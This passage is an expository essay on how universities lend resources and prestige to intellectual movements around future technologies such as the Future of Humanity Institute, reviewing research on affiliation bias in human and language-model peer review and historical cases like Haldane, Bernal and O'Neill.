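# How Universities Help Build Intellectual Movements Around Future Technology

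## What an intellectual movement is and what a university can give it

Since the 1980s, several groups have organised themselves around technologies that did not exist when they began: machines that would build objects atom by atom, treatments that would extend people's physical and mental abilities far beyond their present limits, and computers that would outthink any person. Their members wrote to one another, founded associations and raised money. They also repeatedly tried to get their subject into universities.

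The best-known attempt is the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with enough money for three years. It closed in April 2024 after nearly nineteen years, about six times as long as planned. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, finds it surprising that the institute ever started, because academic funders like work that already has prestige, a track record, a definite target and a home in some discipline, and the institute began with none of these. In its farewell statement, the institute nevertheless credits itself with helping to create several new fields. Both accounts come from insiders, and Sandberg acknowledges that associates elsewhere did much of the work of building those fields.

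### The movements and where they met

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The movement concerned with existential risk consists of people who want scholars to study such risks and governments to reduce them. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on what they find. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, though the same people have often held several.

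Transhumanists met online well before they met in universities. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community whose mailing list had grown up around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism more academically respectable. Bostrom published his early paper on existential risks in the association's journal in 2002. By Ough's account, he worried then that nanotechnology or machine intelligence might cut short humanity's progress toward a transhuman future. So the study of existential risk began, at least for Bostrom, as part of transhumanist thinking, and only later gained supporters who cared little for the rest of transhumanism.

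Effective altruism had a founder inside a university from the start. Toby Ord was already a philosopher at Oxford when he helped to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. Longtermism got its name later, although Bostrom had made a version of the argument years before: if the future could hold an enormous amount of happiness, then any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. These people had to persuade colleagues at their own university, which was possibly easier than finding a way in from a mailing list.

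### What makes it a movement

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) defines a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme, or some other project of thought, against resistance from others in the same intellectual community. The paper aims to explain how new disciplines, subfields and schools of thought arise and change what scholars work on. Sociologists had written many case studies on this question but had developed very little general theory.

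An intellectual movement has a more or less coherent programme that its core members knowingly pursue. The practices it recommends are contentious by the standards of its field. That makes it political, in the sense that a change in ideas would also move attention, posts and money from some people to others. Its members coordinate their efforts, and it exists for a limited time. Some movements aim to take up a neglected topic, others to bring a new theory or method to an old one, and others to redraw the boundaries between fields.

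Resistance matters because people with an uncontroversial idea don't need a movement and can simply do ordinary research, as *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, points out. Bostrom and his colleagues did need a movement. Sandberg remembers that people sneered at many of the institute's topics at first, and he calls the remedy field-building. Field-builders convince other researchers that a topic deserves study, show that progress on it is possible, write research agendas, set up organisations and, if all goes well, help steer money towards the field.

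Unlike a movement, a discipline has departments, degrees and journals that routinely train its next generation, so nobody has to campaign for it. A movement ends when it fails, or when it succeeds and its members become ordinary specialists. A school of thought is looser than a movement because people can share a doctrine or a style of argument without organising or even meeting. The organised group most like a school of thought is the theory group, which Parker (2025) defines as a small research group that develops a new theory and works together to get other scientists to accept it. One movement may contain several theory groups.

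Frickel and Gross based their model of intellectual movements on social movements but were careful to distinguish the two. Intellectual movements involve far fewer people, and the public may never notice the changes they seek. Participants risk their professional reputation, whereas protesters may risk prison, and the leaders tend to come from the upper ranks of the intellectual world. The tactics are also less dramatic, mostly editing, publishing and arranging conferences.

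Finally, a lobby wants a decision from a government or a company, and it can get one without changing any researcher's mind. In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel gave the example of American opponents of climate science, who organised early and blocked serious policy on emissions while scientists kept producing more and better data.

The future-technology groups fit more than one of these categories. Sandberg writes that the Oxford institute preferred to take its ideas beyond academia to policymakers, entrepreneurs and the public, as a social movement or a lobby does. The same people also wanted philosophers and computer scientists to change what they studied. Frickel and Gross's theory covers only this academic aim, so judging the whole enterprise by it would be a mistake.

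### How a university is put together

Universities vary, but a faculty or department usually looks after each discipline. It appoints teachers, examines students and in practice decides what counts as good work. (Americans usually use "the faculty" to mean the teaching staff, but here it means an organisation, such as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which has a chair, accounts and administrators.) Oxford and Cambridge also have colleges, which are self-governing bodies that house and tutor students and elect their own fellows. A scholar there may hold a college fellowship, a faculty post, or both, and outsiders usually don't know which.

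A research centre, often called an institute, is a unit that does research on a theme. It belongs to a host department, faculty or school, but is usually funded by outside money. The host employs the centre's staff and controls its hiring, accounts and contracts, so a director who has raised a great deal of money can still need the host's signature to hire an assistant.

Rank also affects who can take up a new subject. Jappe and Heinze (2016), in *Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields*, treat the professor as the smallest unit in a university that can decide to do so. Professors have both the right and the duty to make that decision independently, whereas junior researchers and students typically need permission. A permanent post adds job security to that freedom. Researchers on fixed-term contracts, often of two or three years, have to consider what the next appointment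 panel will think of their work.

Universities get two main kinds of money. Basic funding comes from the state, fees or the endowment, and isn't tied to particular projects. Grants come from an outside funder for a stated purpose. Jappe and Heinze use this distinction to describe two ways a new field can enter a university. It can displace an old field, for example when a professor retires and the department hires someone with a different speciality. Or the university can use new money to layer it on top of the existing fields. Displacement meets opposition because somebody loses by it, and established professors have ways of preventing it. Layering takes little away from them. A donor who offers to pay for a whole new centre is offering to add a layer, which partly explains how an odd subject could enter an old faculty without the faculty first having to be convinced of its worth.

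### Four conditions and what a university can supply

Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions about when movements arise and succeed. Each is a statement of likelihood, other things being equal.

A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their day. Breaking with the mainstream is professionally risky, and people need to be dissatisfied, not just ambitious, to do it. Senior people are in the best position to take that risk. One of the article's examples is Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, then the dominant theorist in American sociology, which led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. A university can provide status through a professorship or fellowship. The prestige makes others willing to listen to a person before they have judged the work.

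The future-technology movements don't fit well with the theory's assumption that a movement's leaders already have high status. Bostrom had already formed his complaint when he arrived at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, but he was not yet eminent. Outsiders with political aims also did much to create women's studies and Asian American studies. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel named Mikaila Arthur's work on how outside social movements change the academy as one useful extension of the theory. A movement without eminent founders may have more reason to seek a university, because it has to borrow the status its leaders lack.

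The broadest of the four propositions is that movements do better when conditions give them access to the resources they need. *R5* lists resources including jobs for participants, intellectual prestige and organisational support, and treats money and opportunities to publish as the basis for the rest. Universities can provide nearly all of these, including salaries, offices, eligibility for research grants and an institutional affiliation for authors. They also provide introductions. According to Ough, Bostrom's membership of the Philosophy Faculty gave him access to James Martin, the technology entrepreneur whose donation paid for the institute. But Frickel and Gross add that a movement's members eventually need secure academic positions, and a centre that depends on grants and short contracts does not provide them.

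This part of the theory is somewhat circular. Frickel and Gross define success as gaining adherents, prestige and a degree of institutional stability, but they also count prestige and posts among the causes of success. A research centre, for example, is a resource for a movement and also a sign that the movement is already doing well. Only evidence of what a movement had before it grew and what it acquired afterwards could separate the causes of success from its results.

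A movement is also more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where its members can spend time with potential recruits. Frickel and Gross have in mind departments, laboratories, conferences and research retreats, especially those with ties to graduate programmes. A university brings in undecided young people every autumn, many of them looking for a subject, and keeps them in the same place for years. The Extropians could not easily have built this for themselves, because a mailing list collects people who are already sympathetic.

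The last proposition concerns framing, which is how members present their ideas to address the concerns of people already in the field. Scholars see themselves as certain kinds of thinker and consider whether a new project fits that self-image. Members also have to say what they have in common, tell a story about where the movement came from and place it in relation to its rivals. A host discipline helps with all of this because it provides a vocabulary, respectable predecessors and journals whose referees know how to judge a submission. But it also sets limits. Sandberg says the institute's early staff felt obliged to write academically legible papers, meaning papers in a form that an established discipline could recognise and judge. A paper that is legible to philosophers may still mean nothing to an engineer.

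### How far the evidence supports the theory

Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) describes as a nonprofit concerned with the risks of an "intelligence explosion", in which a few insights about artificial intelligence quickly lead to machines far cleverer than people. The interview was part of a series with outside experts, several of them specialists in computer security. MIRI belonged to a movement with a contentious subject, and it was asking a sociologist how such subjects win acceptance.

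Muehlhauser asked who was going to use this research. Frickel replied that the theory was still being developed as a practical guide to organising experts, and that its obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. He thought the common belief that the best new ideas drive science was largely mistaken. In his view, new ideas are necessary, but they succeed when their champions build networks and alliances.

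Frickel and Gross follow a tradition in the sociology of science that treats the acceptance of an idea as the outcome of a social process, and so does not use the idea's truth to explain its success. Readers need not share this methodological choice. It distorts the facts less for claims about machines that nobody has built, where decisive experiments are hard to find, than it would for the history of antibiotics, for example. But because their theory sets aside the quality of arguments from the start, it cannot show that quality mattered little.

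Frickel acknowledged that he and Gross had derived their propositions from case studies, including some of failed movements, and that a case study describes one instance in detail without showing what holds in general. He wanted explicit comparisons to test whether movements arise in the same way in different disciplines and countries, whether some kinds of academic institution are better at nurturing them, and whether they come in waves, as protests do. He suspected that they might come in waves, pointing to the new social sciences of the 1930s and the degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies of the 1970s, but he had no systematic way of identifying movements across fields and decades. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* separately argues that Frickel and Gross offer generalisations about helpful conditions but say little about how particular institutions or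 networks produce movements, and that "general theory" is too grand a name for their work.

Much of the later work has added more cases. *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements* (Hambrick and Chen, 2008) builds a model from the rise of one field, strategic management, within business schools. In this model, an aspiring field has to distinguish itself from its neighbours, mobilise people and resources, and establish its legitimacy. These demands conflict somewhat, since a field must claim to do what existing fields cannot while behaving enough like them to be accepted. Parker spent fifteen years observing the Resilience Alliance, a theory group in sustainability science, and describes how friendship, faith and fun help hold such a group together. Both studies enrich the theory, but each covers a single case, so we can't tell from them how often the theory is right.

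Jappe and Heinze come closer to the comparison of institutions that Frickel had asked for, though they did not set out to test his theory. They traced how quickly state universities in Germany and the United States took up two breakthroughs of the 1980s, the scanning tunnelling microscope and the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckminsterfullerenes. American universities moved faster overall, but their lead was small in the first five years and widened in the next five. Of the universities that eventually worked on the microscope, 4 of 25 American ones and 2 of 14 German ones had started in earnest within five years, which are nearly equal shares. For the carbon molecules, the figures were 6 of 40 and none of 21.

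To explain it, Jappe and Heinze used staff and budget records from California and Bavaria. In the mid-1980s, professors made up about 45 per cent of scientific staff at the University of California and 22 per cent in Bavaria. California had more people who could change subject on their own authority. It also had much more grant money relative to basic funding, and so more room for layering. This fits the proposition about resources well. But the detailed evidence comes from four universities, and both breakthroughs later earned Nobel Prizes. A field with laboratory results like these is an easier case than one whose subject matter lies in the future.

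The largest relevant study is of ideas rather than movements. In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) used software to identify 56,540 new terms that entered the titles and abstracts of scientific articles from 1993 onwards, and counted how many articles used each term in each later year. One of their hypotheses, drawn from Frickel and Gross, was that an idea spreads further if the same champions stay with it. In their statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in the persistence of champions was associated with about 2 per cent more articles (a coefficient of 0.021 on the logarithm of the expected number).

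| A rise of one standard deviation in... | Change in expected articles using the idea |
|---|---|
| consistent links with the same established ideas | +53% |
| placement inside a well-connected research topic | +25% |
| links with prominent ideas | +15% |
| prominence of the authors who use it | +5% |
| persistence of the same authors over time | +2% |
| close collaboration among its authors | −15% |

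On these figures, how an idea fits with existing knowledge matters a good deal more than who promotes it. This favours the proposition about framing over explanations based on eminent or tireless champions. The negative figure in the last row means that ideas spread less when the people who use them already work closely together, and more when they reach groups of scientists who have no connection with one another. If this result carries over to movements, a tight circle of enthusiasts becomes a handicap after a certain point, and a university is useful to them partly because it has many people they don't know.

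Whether it does carry over is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues measured an author's prominence by position in collaboration networks, so their small figure does not directly measure the effect of a title or a famous university. Their data also leave out ideas that no journal would print. A university affiliation might help most before publication, when an editor or a hiring committee decides whether to take a subject seriously. No one seems to have carried out the study Frickel hoped to do in 2014, which would systematically identify and code movements across disciplines and over long periods.

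## How much a famous affiliation changes the reception of an idea

Most experiments on prestige have studied the editors and reviewers who decide what journals and conferences accept. The experimenters usually keep the work the same and change the name or university on it, and the verdict often changes. That alone doesn't show that anyone has judged badly, because an affiliation can affect a reader in three ways, and only one is necessarily a mistake.

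A famous affiliation can be evidence of quality to a reader who knows nothing else about a paper, because famous universities have many applicants and try to choose good ones. Readers may also treat the affiliation as an endorsement, assuming that people at the university have examined the work and think well of it. How much weight this deserves depends on whether they have examined it. A philosophy faculty may have appointed someone for work on probability and have no opinion about that person's forecasts. Finally, an affiliation can bias readers into thinking better of the work than their information justifies, whatever its quality.

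### How far a university post should change a reader's mind

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of speculative research programmes are sound, and that 30% of sound programmes and 10% of unsound ones win a university post. Out of 1,000 programmes, 30 of the 100 sound ones and 90 of the 900 unsound ones would win posts. A programme with a post would therefore have a 25% chance of being sound.

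The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that a programme is sound start at 1 to 9, and a post triples them to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Only the ratio between the two success rates matters, so rates of 3% and 1% would give the same answer. The post raises the probability of soundness from 10% to 25%, but three out of four programmes with posts are still unsound.

Now suppose the founder won the post for unrelated work, and success in that work has no bearing on whether the programme is sound. Sound and unsound programmes are then equally likely to have a founder with such a post, so the chance that this one is sound stays at 10%. A reader who still raises it to 25% has mistaken an endorsement of the founder for an endorsement of the programme.

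Readers who have studied the work should also adjust their view by less than 15 points, because they learn from the appointment only what the university noticed and they missed. This matters for the experiments because reviewers in several of them had the whole paper to read.

### The same paper under different names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci took twelve articles that psychologists at prestigious American departments had published, each in a different well-regarded journal. They replaced the names of the authors and institutions with fictitious ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that an article was a resubmission. Nine articles received a full review, and the journals rejected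 eight of them, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws". Sixteen of the eighteen reviewers had advised against publication.

Peters and Ceci's study had no comparison group, since nobody resubmitted the articles under their real authors' names. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection regardless of the name on it, at least eight would be rejected about 44% of the time. Articles good enough to publish once should do better than the average submission, but possibly not by much, because reviewers disagree a great deal. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites a trial at a machine-learning conference, which implied that repeating the selection would have accepted only 38 to 64% of the same papers. Peters and Ceci also changed the authors' names and institutions together,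 so their study can't show which of the two mattered.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment that included an anonymous version for comparison. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author. The manuscript these reviewers then received named only Smith, only Inoua or no author.

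| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (little known) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

A good part of this gap is probably bias, though perhaps not all of it. A laureate's papers are presumably better than average, and Smith really was one of the authors. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six questions about the manuscript, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A reviewer can judge a table by looking at it, so it is hard to see what useful information the author's fame adds. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises people's ratings of everything else.

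However, the experiment tested personal fame rather than university affiliation, because Smith and Inoua both worked at the same institute at Chapman University. It also used only one paper and one very famous man. Tomkins and colleagues summarise a similar study by Okike and colleagues (2016), in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal judged a paper more favourably when they could see its supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. A little-known philosopher would be unlikely to benefit as much from an Oxford affiliation.

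### When the university is what reviewers recognise

Tomkins and colleagues come closer to isolating the university's effect. They randomly split the reviewers for WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, into two groups. One group could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review), while the other could not (double-blind review). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

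Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable score by a factor of 1.58 for papers from the world's top 50 computer science universities, 1.63 for papers with a famous author, and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A factor of 1.58 raises a one in four chance of a favourable score to about 35%. The statistical model estimated these effects together, so the figure for universities doesn't simply reflect the famous people who work at them. Reviewers who saw the names gave similar scores on average to those who didn't, which suggests that seeing the names changed which papers reviewers favoured but did not make them kinder in general.

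These figures rely on a poor measure of paper quality. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using the scores of the reviewers who couldn't see names, but each paper had only two such scores, and the correlation between them was 0.38. If top universities do submit better papers, the adjustment misses some of that difference, which can then look like an effect of the name. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that under such conditions the test can have a 50% or higher chance of finding a bias that doesn't exist, even when it is designed to keep that chance below 5%. The WSDM result may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than its small p-values suggest.

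Other studies of institutional prestige have produced conflicting results. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review* between 1987 and 1989, which Tomkins and colleagues also describe, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the top universities did about equally well either way, while those at middling ones did better when reviewers could see who they were. At the American Heart Association's annual meetings, by contrast, single-blind review of about 13,000 abstracts favoured prestigious American institutions.

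The best evidence against a large effect comes from *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021). They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to political science, to rate an abstract from their own field. The scientists saw the same abstract with an address at a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad. Two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the lower-status university. Across all fields, any effect on the main rating was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

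Nielsen and colleagues had far more participants than the experiments at WSDM or the finance journal, and they registered their analysis in advance. But the task was artificial, because they asked people to read an abstract carefully and nothing depended on the answer. They acknowledge that scientists might still ignore work from obscure places without reading it. *The present and future of peer review* concludes more generally that biases in reviewing depend heavily on context, which seems fair given how much these results vary.

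### Getting someone to read it

Prestige also affects whether people choose to read the work, though in the two experiments that measured this, it affected that choice less than it affected the verdicts. At WSDM, reviewers chose from a list of titles and bid for the papers they wanted to review. Reviewers who could also see the authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers than those who could not, and their odds of bidding were slightly higher for papers from top universities (by a factor of 1.13) and top companies (1.17). In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 38.5% of those who replied to an invitation naming Smith agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% when the invitation named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

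Reviewers who agreed to read the paper knowing that Inoua had written it were milder than those who found out only after agreeing, which partly made up for the harsher treatment of unknown authors. A movement without famous members may also get a fairer hearing from people who have chosen to listen, though fewer people will choose to.

*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) covers 110,303 submissions to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020, but has no controlled comparison. *Science* accepted 11.6% of papers whose corresponding author came from the most prestigious fifth of institutions, and 3.4% from the bottom two fifths. Its editors reject most submissions without sending them to outside reviewers. After allowing for topic, team size, country and gender, the advantage of the most prestigious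 institutions was about three times as large when editors chose which papers to send out as it was at the final decision.

The gap between famous and obscure universities may shrink at peer review because reviewers focus on the paper, while hurried editors focus on the university's name. It could also shrink because editors are strict. Papers from obscure universities that got past them would then be unusually good, which would narrow the gap even if reviewers were just as impressed by prestige. Zhang and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They also can't separate bias from quality, since rich universities have better equipment and more staff, and so may produce better papers.

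*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018, hiding authors' names from reviewers. The most prestigious authors' scores fell after the switch. Papers rejected under double-blind review went on to collect fewer citations than those rejected when reviewers could see names, which suggests that selection improved. The paper attributes the improvement to a reduction in biases other than prestige, and it compares different years, so other changes may have contributed. Still, it found no sign that hiding names deprived reviewers of valuable information.

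### Software as a reader

Researchers also use language models to find and help review papers, so some recent experiments have tested whether the models respond to prestige. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 ICLR papers, changing only the author's details. All nine tended to favour highly ranked universities, but most ratings didn't change. The gap was widest with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which scored accepted papers higher under the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons, higher under the lower-ranked one in 7%, and the same in the rest. In one review, it wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

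*When AI reviews science* (2026) added a sentence to the model's instructions about where the paper came from. Describing the source as a "world-leading lab" raised the average score by 0.25 points, while "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72. But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation in two other models across 165 papers. One model gave average scores of 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious universities and 7.38 with obscure ones.

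That isn't much of a recommendation for the models, because they hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones and so had little judgement for a famous name to bias. Working from the text alone, they gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, including clear rejects that human reviewers had given 3.4. They also missed almost 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, in which language models chose which of ten papers best answered a question. The researchers then swapped prestige details, such as venue, citations and affiliations, between high-status and low-status papers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed 22 to 27% of their choices, and five smaller models changed 33 to 63%. Some of these changes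 may be random, because the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question. When the researchers instead gave a middling paper inflated credentials, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it slightly less often than expected by chance.

In a pilot with three of the smaller models, Jinadu and colleagues estimated how much each detail mattered and found a weight of 35% for the journal or conference and 3% for the university. If that holds for other models, a university will help an idea through these systems mainly by helping its authors publish in well-known journals and conferences.

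### How ideas travel between universities

A university also affects how far an idea can spread through the people it trains. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, using hiring records from all 205 departments that grant doctorates in computer science in the United States and Canada. Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore had used the same records in a 2015 study, which measured a department's prestige by its success in placing its graduates as professors elsewhere. Only 18 departments had trained half of the 5,032 professors, and 12% of the professors worked in a more prestigious department than the one that had trained them. Wapman and colleagues (2022) found the same broad pattern across American universities, where a small minority of institutions trains a large majority of professors.

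Morgan and colleagues followed five research topics through these departments and counted 241 cases of a department taking one up. In 88 cases (37%), the department had hired someone who already worked on the topic, and four out of five of those hires came from a more prestigious university. Some of this would happen by coincidence, so they compared the figures with results from randomly shuffled paper titles. Hiring played a larger part than chance would explain for topic modelling, incremental computation, quantum computing and mechanism design, but not for deep learning (35% against an expected 34%), perhaps because the topic became so popular that existing staff took it up.

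They then simulated the spread of an idea along the hiring links. A department that adopts the idea gets one chance to pass it along each link to a department that has hired its graduates, and succeeds with probability *p*, which represents the idea's quality. Good ideas spread widely from almost anywhere, though more slowly from obscure places. Weaker ideas travelled much further if they began at a prestigious department. Morgan and colleagues summarise the trade-off in an effective probability,

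*p\** = −*p* / log(1 − *d*),

where *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. By this formula, an idea from the second tenth needs about twice the *p* of one from the top tenth to spread equally far, and an idea from the fifth tenth needs between six and seven times as much.

In the simulation, the advantage comes entirely from some universities having more graduates in more posts. Bias plays no part, because departments have no information about where an idea came from. The simulation assumes that good ideas are equally likely to begin anywhere and that they travel mainly through hiring. Letting ideas also jump at random between unconnected departments helped the least prestigious universities only modestly. This suggests that a department with doctoral students may offer a movement something that a research centre without them cannot, however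 famous the university.

Morgan and colleagues describe hiring as an implicit endorsement of the university that trained the new professor. When another university takes up a programme, that should count as another full vote for the programme only if the university examined it independently. In the worked example, one post raised the chance that a programme was sound from 10% to 25%. If a second university examined the programme independently and was also three times as likely to create a post for a sound programme as for an unsound one, its decision to do so would triple the odds again, from 3:9 to 9:9, and raise the chance to 50%.

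But suppose the second university copied the first. Every programme with one post would then get another, including all 90 unsound ones, and the chance that a programme with two posts was sound would still be 25%. Anyone who counted the second post as independent evidence would be twice as confident as they should be. Real appointments usually fall somewhere in between, because the second university does some checking of its own but also knows what the first one decided. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of universities with posts in a subject how many separate judgements were made.

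### What the studies cannot show about speculative work

All of these experiments used work in established fields, where reviewers have some idea of what a good paper looks like but still often disagree. Work on machines that nobody has built has fewer agreed standards, so reviewers might rely more on the author's affiliation, or they might dismiss the subject whatever the affiliation. No experiment like those at WSDM or the finance journal has tested either possibility.

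Established fields also have ways of correcting a first impression. If reviewers are too kind to a laureate's paper, other people can reanalyse the data. If a famous department promotes a computing method that doesn't work, programmers will stop using it. Claims about the distant future can seldom be tested this way while the people who made them are still working. The reputation a programme gets from its university, deserved or not, could therefore last much longer than it would in psychology or finance.

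The same lack of results makes it hard to say how much weight a post should have. In a field like medicine, the figure of three in the worked example could come from real data, because researchers could check which programmes turned out to be right and how many of those had won posts. There is no such record for speculation about the future. If sound programmes were only one and a half times as likely as unsound ones to win a post, winning one would raise the chance that a programme is sound from 10% to 14%. If they were ten times as likely, the chance would rise to 53%. It might not rise at all if the post existed mainly because a donor had offered to pay for it.

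Finally, the people in these studies were nearly all specialists who could examine the work. The future-technology movements also wanted to reach officials, journalists, donors and students, most of whom can't check an argument about machine intelligence or nanotechnology in any detail. These readers have better reason than a reviewer to rely on a university's name, and they are less likely to know whether the university appointed someone for the work in question.

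## What professorships, fellowships and other titles vouch for

A journalist can truthfully write "of Cambridge University" after the name of a professor, a visitor on a three-month stay or the person who looks after a laboratory's computers. But different people chose each of them, and checked different things before doing so. Practice varies between countries and universities, but the usual arrangements are roughly these:

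| Tie | Who usually decides | How long it lasts | What they examine | Does that include speculative work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent chair | A selection committee, with advice from outside specialists | Until retirement | Years of research in a discipline | Only if the candidate had already done some |
| Named post | The same people as for an unnamed post of that rank | Permanent or fixed-term | The same as for an unnamed post | The same as for an unnamed post |
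| Fixed-term fellowship | A committee of a college, faculty or funder | Often two to five years | Past work and a research plan | In outline, if the plan is about it |
| Research associate | The head of a funded project | Usually until the grant ends | Ability to do that project | Only if the project is about it |
| Visitor | A member of staff who invites them, and the head of department | Weeks to a year or so | Often very little | Seldom |
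| Doctorate | Examiners | For life | A thesis or a set of publications | Only what the candidate submitted |
| Support staff | A manager | As long as the job lasts | Technical or administrative skill | No |

American universities usually grant tenure, the security of a permanent post, after a probation of several years. A committee choosing a physics professor may consider what the candidate has written about the distant future, but it doesn't have to, and it can't assess work on a subject the professor takes up ten years later. Some posts are named after a donor or a past scholar, such as the Bertrand Russell chair that the philosopher Huw Price held at Cambridge. The name makes the post sound grander but doesn't mean the holder was checked any further.

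A fixed-term fellowship ranks well below a chair, but it can be better evidence about speculative work. Applicants normally have to describe what they plan to study, so a committee that awards a fellowship for work on human extinction has at least read an outline of that work and preferred it to other applicants' proposals.

### Two Cambridge scientists in the 1920s

In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a humanist society at Cambridge. He imagined, among other things, that people would one day grow children outside the womb, which he called ectogenesis. He published the paper as *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1923), and the title page gives his post as Sir William Dunn Reader in Biochemistry. A reader ranked just below a professor. Dunn was a banker whose estate had given Cambridge money for biochemistry. The publisher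 printed Haldane's post again in its notice for the book, directly above the praise from newspapers.

In his introduction, Haldane defended speculating about unpleasant topics by saying that "the whole business of a university teacher" is to make people think.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal became a lecturer at Cambridge in 1927. In *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929), he wrote that he expected people to colonise space, exchange their bodies for machinery connected to the brain, and finally give up being separate individuals. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper report on the book, called him "a young Cambridge scientist". Another headline, "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS", which the historian Patrick McCray quotes in *Worldly Devils* (2015), was less respectful.

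Cambridge had appointed Haldane for his biochemistry and Bernal for his crystallography, not for predicting the future. Haldane's biochemistry had some bearing on ectogenesis, since keeping an embryo alive is partly a chemical problem, but none on the poetry and religion he also discussed. Bernal's crystallography had little to do with most of his book. A newspaper reader in 1929 would have had trouble telling which predictions drew on a specialist's knowledge and which were an intelligent layman's opinions.

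The books don't seem to have harmed either career. The title page of Haldane's *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927) lists the same readership and a second post, as head of genetics at the John Innes Horticultural Institution. Bernal became assistant director of Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory in 1934, and his work there included studies of vitamins, the enzyme pepsin and the tobacco mosaic virus. Their posts may have protected them, but they may also have needed little protection. Each had written a short popular book alongside much ordinary science. Neither asked colleagues to change what they studied, so neither was leading an intellectual movement in Frickel and Gross's sense or likely to meet the resistance such movements provoke.

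### A physics professor and the L5 Society

Gerard O'Neill's idea of space colonies became the centre of a movement. He was already a physicist at Princeton when he turned to the subject, in 1969 according to the American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry for *The visioneers*, McCray's history of O'Neill and the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler. McCray's term "visioneer" combines "visionary" and "engineer". According to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, it refers to people who went beyond speculating about a technology, producing disciplined design studies and starting projects to bring it closer.

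O'Neill was answering *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report in which the Club of Rome warned that a growing economy would reach the limits of a finite planet. He proposed giant habitats in stable orbits, supplied with energy and materials from space. According to *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he hoped the habitats would spare humanity the near-totalitarian regulation the Club of Rome's remedy seemed to require.

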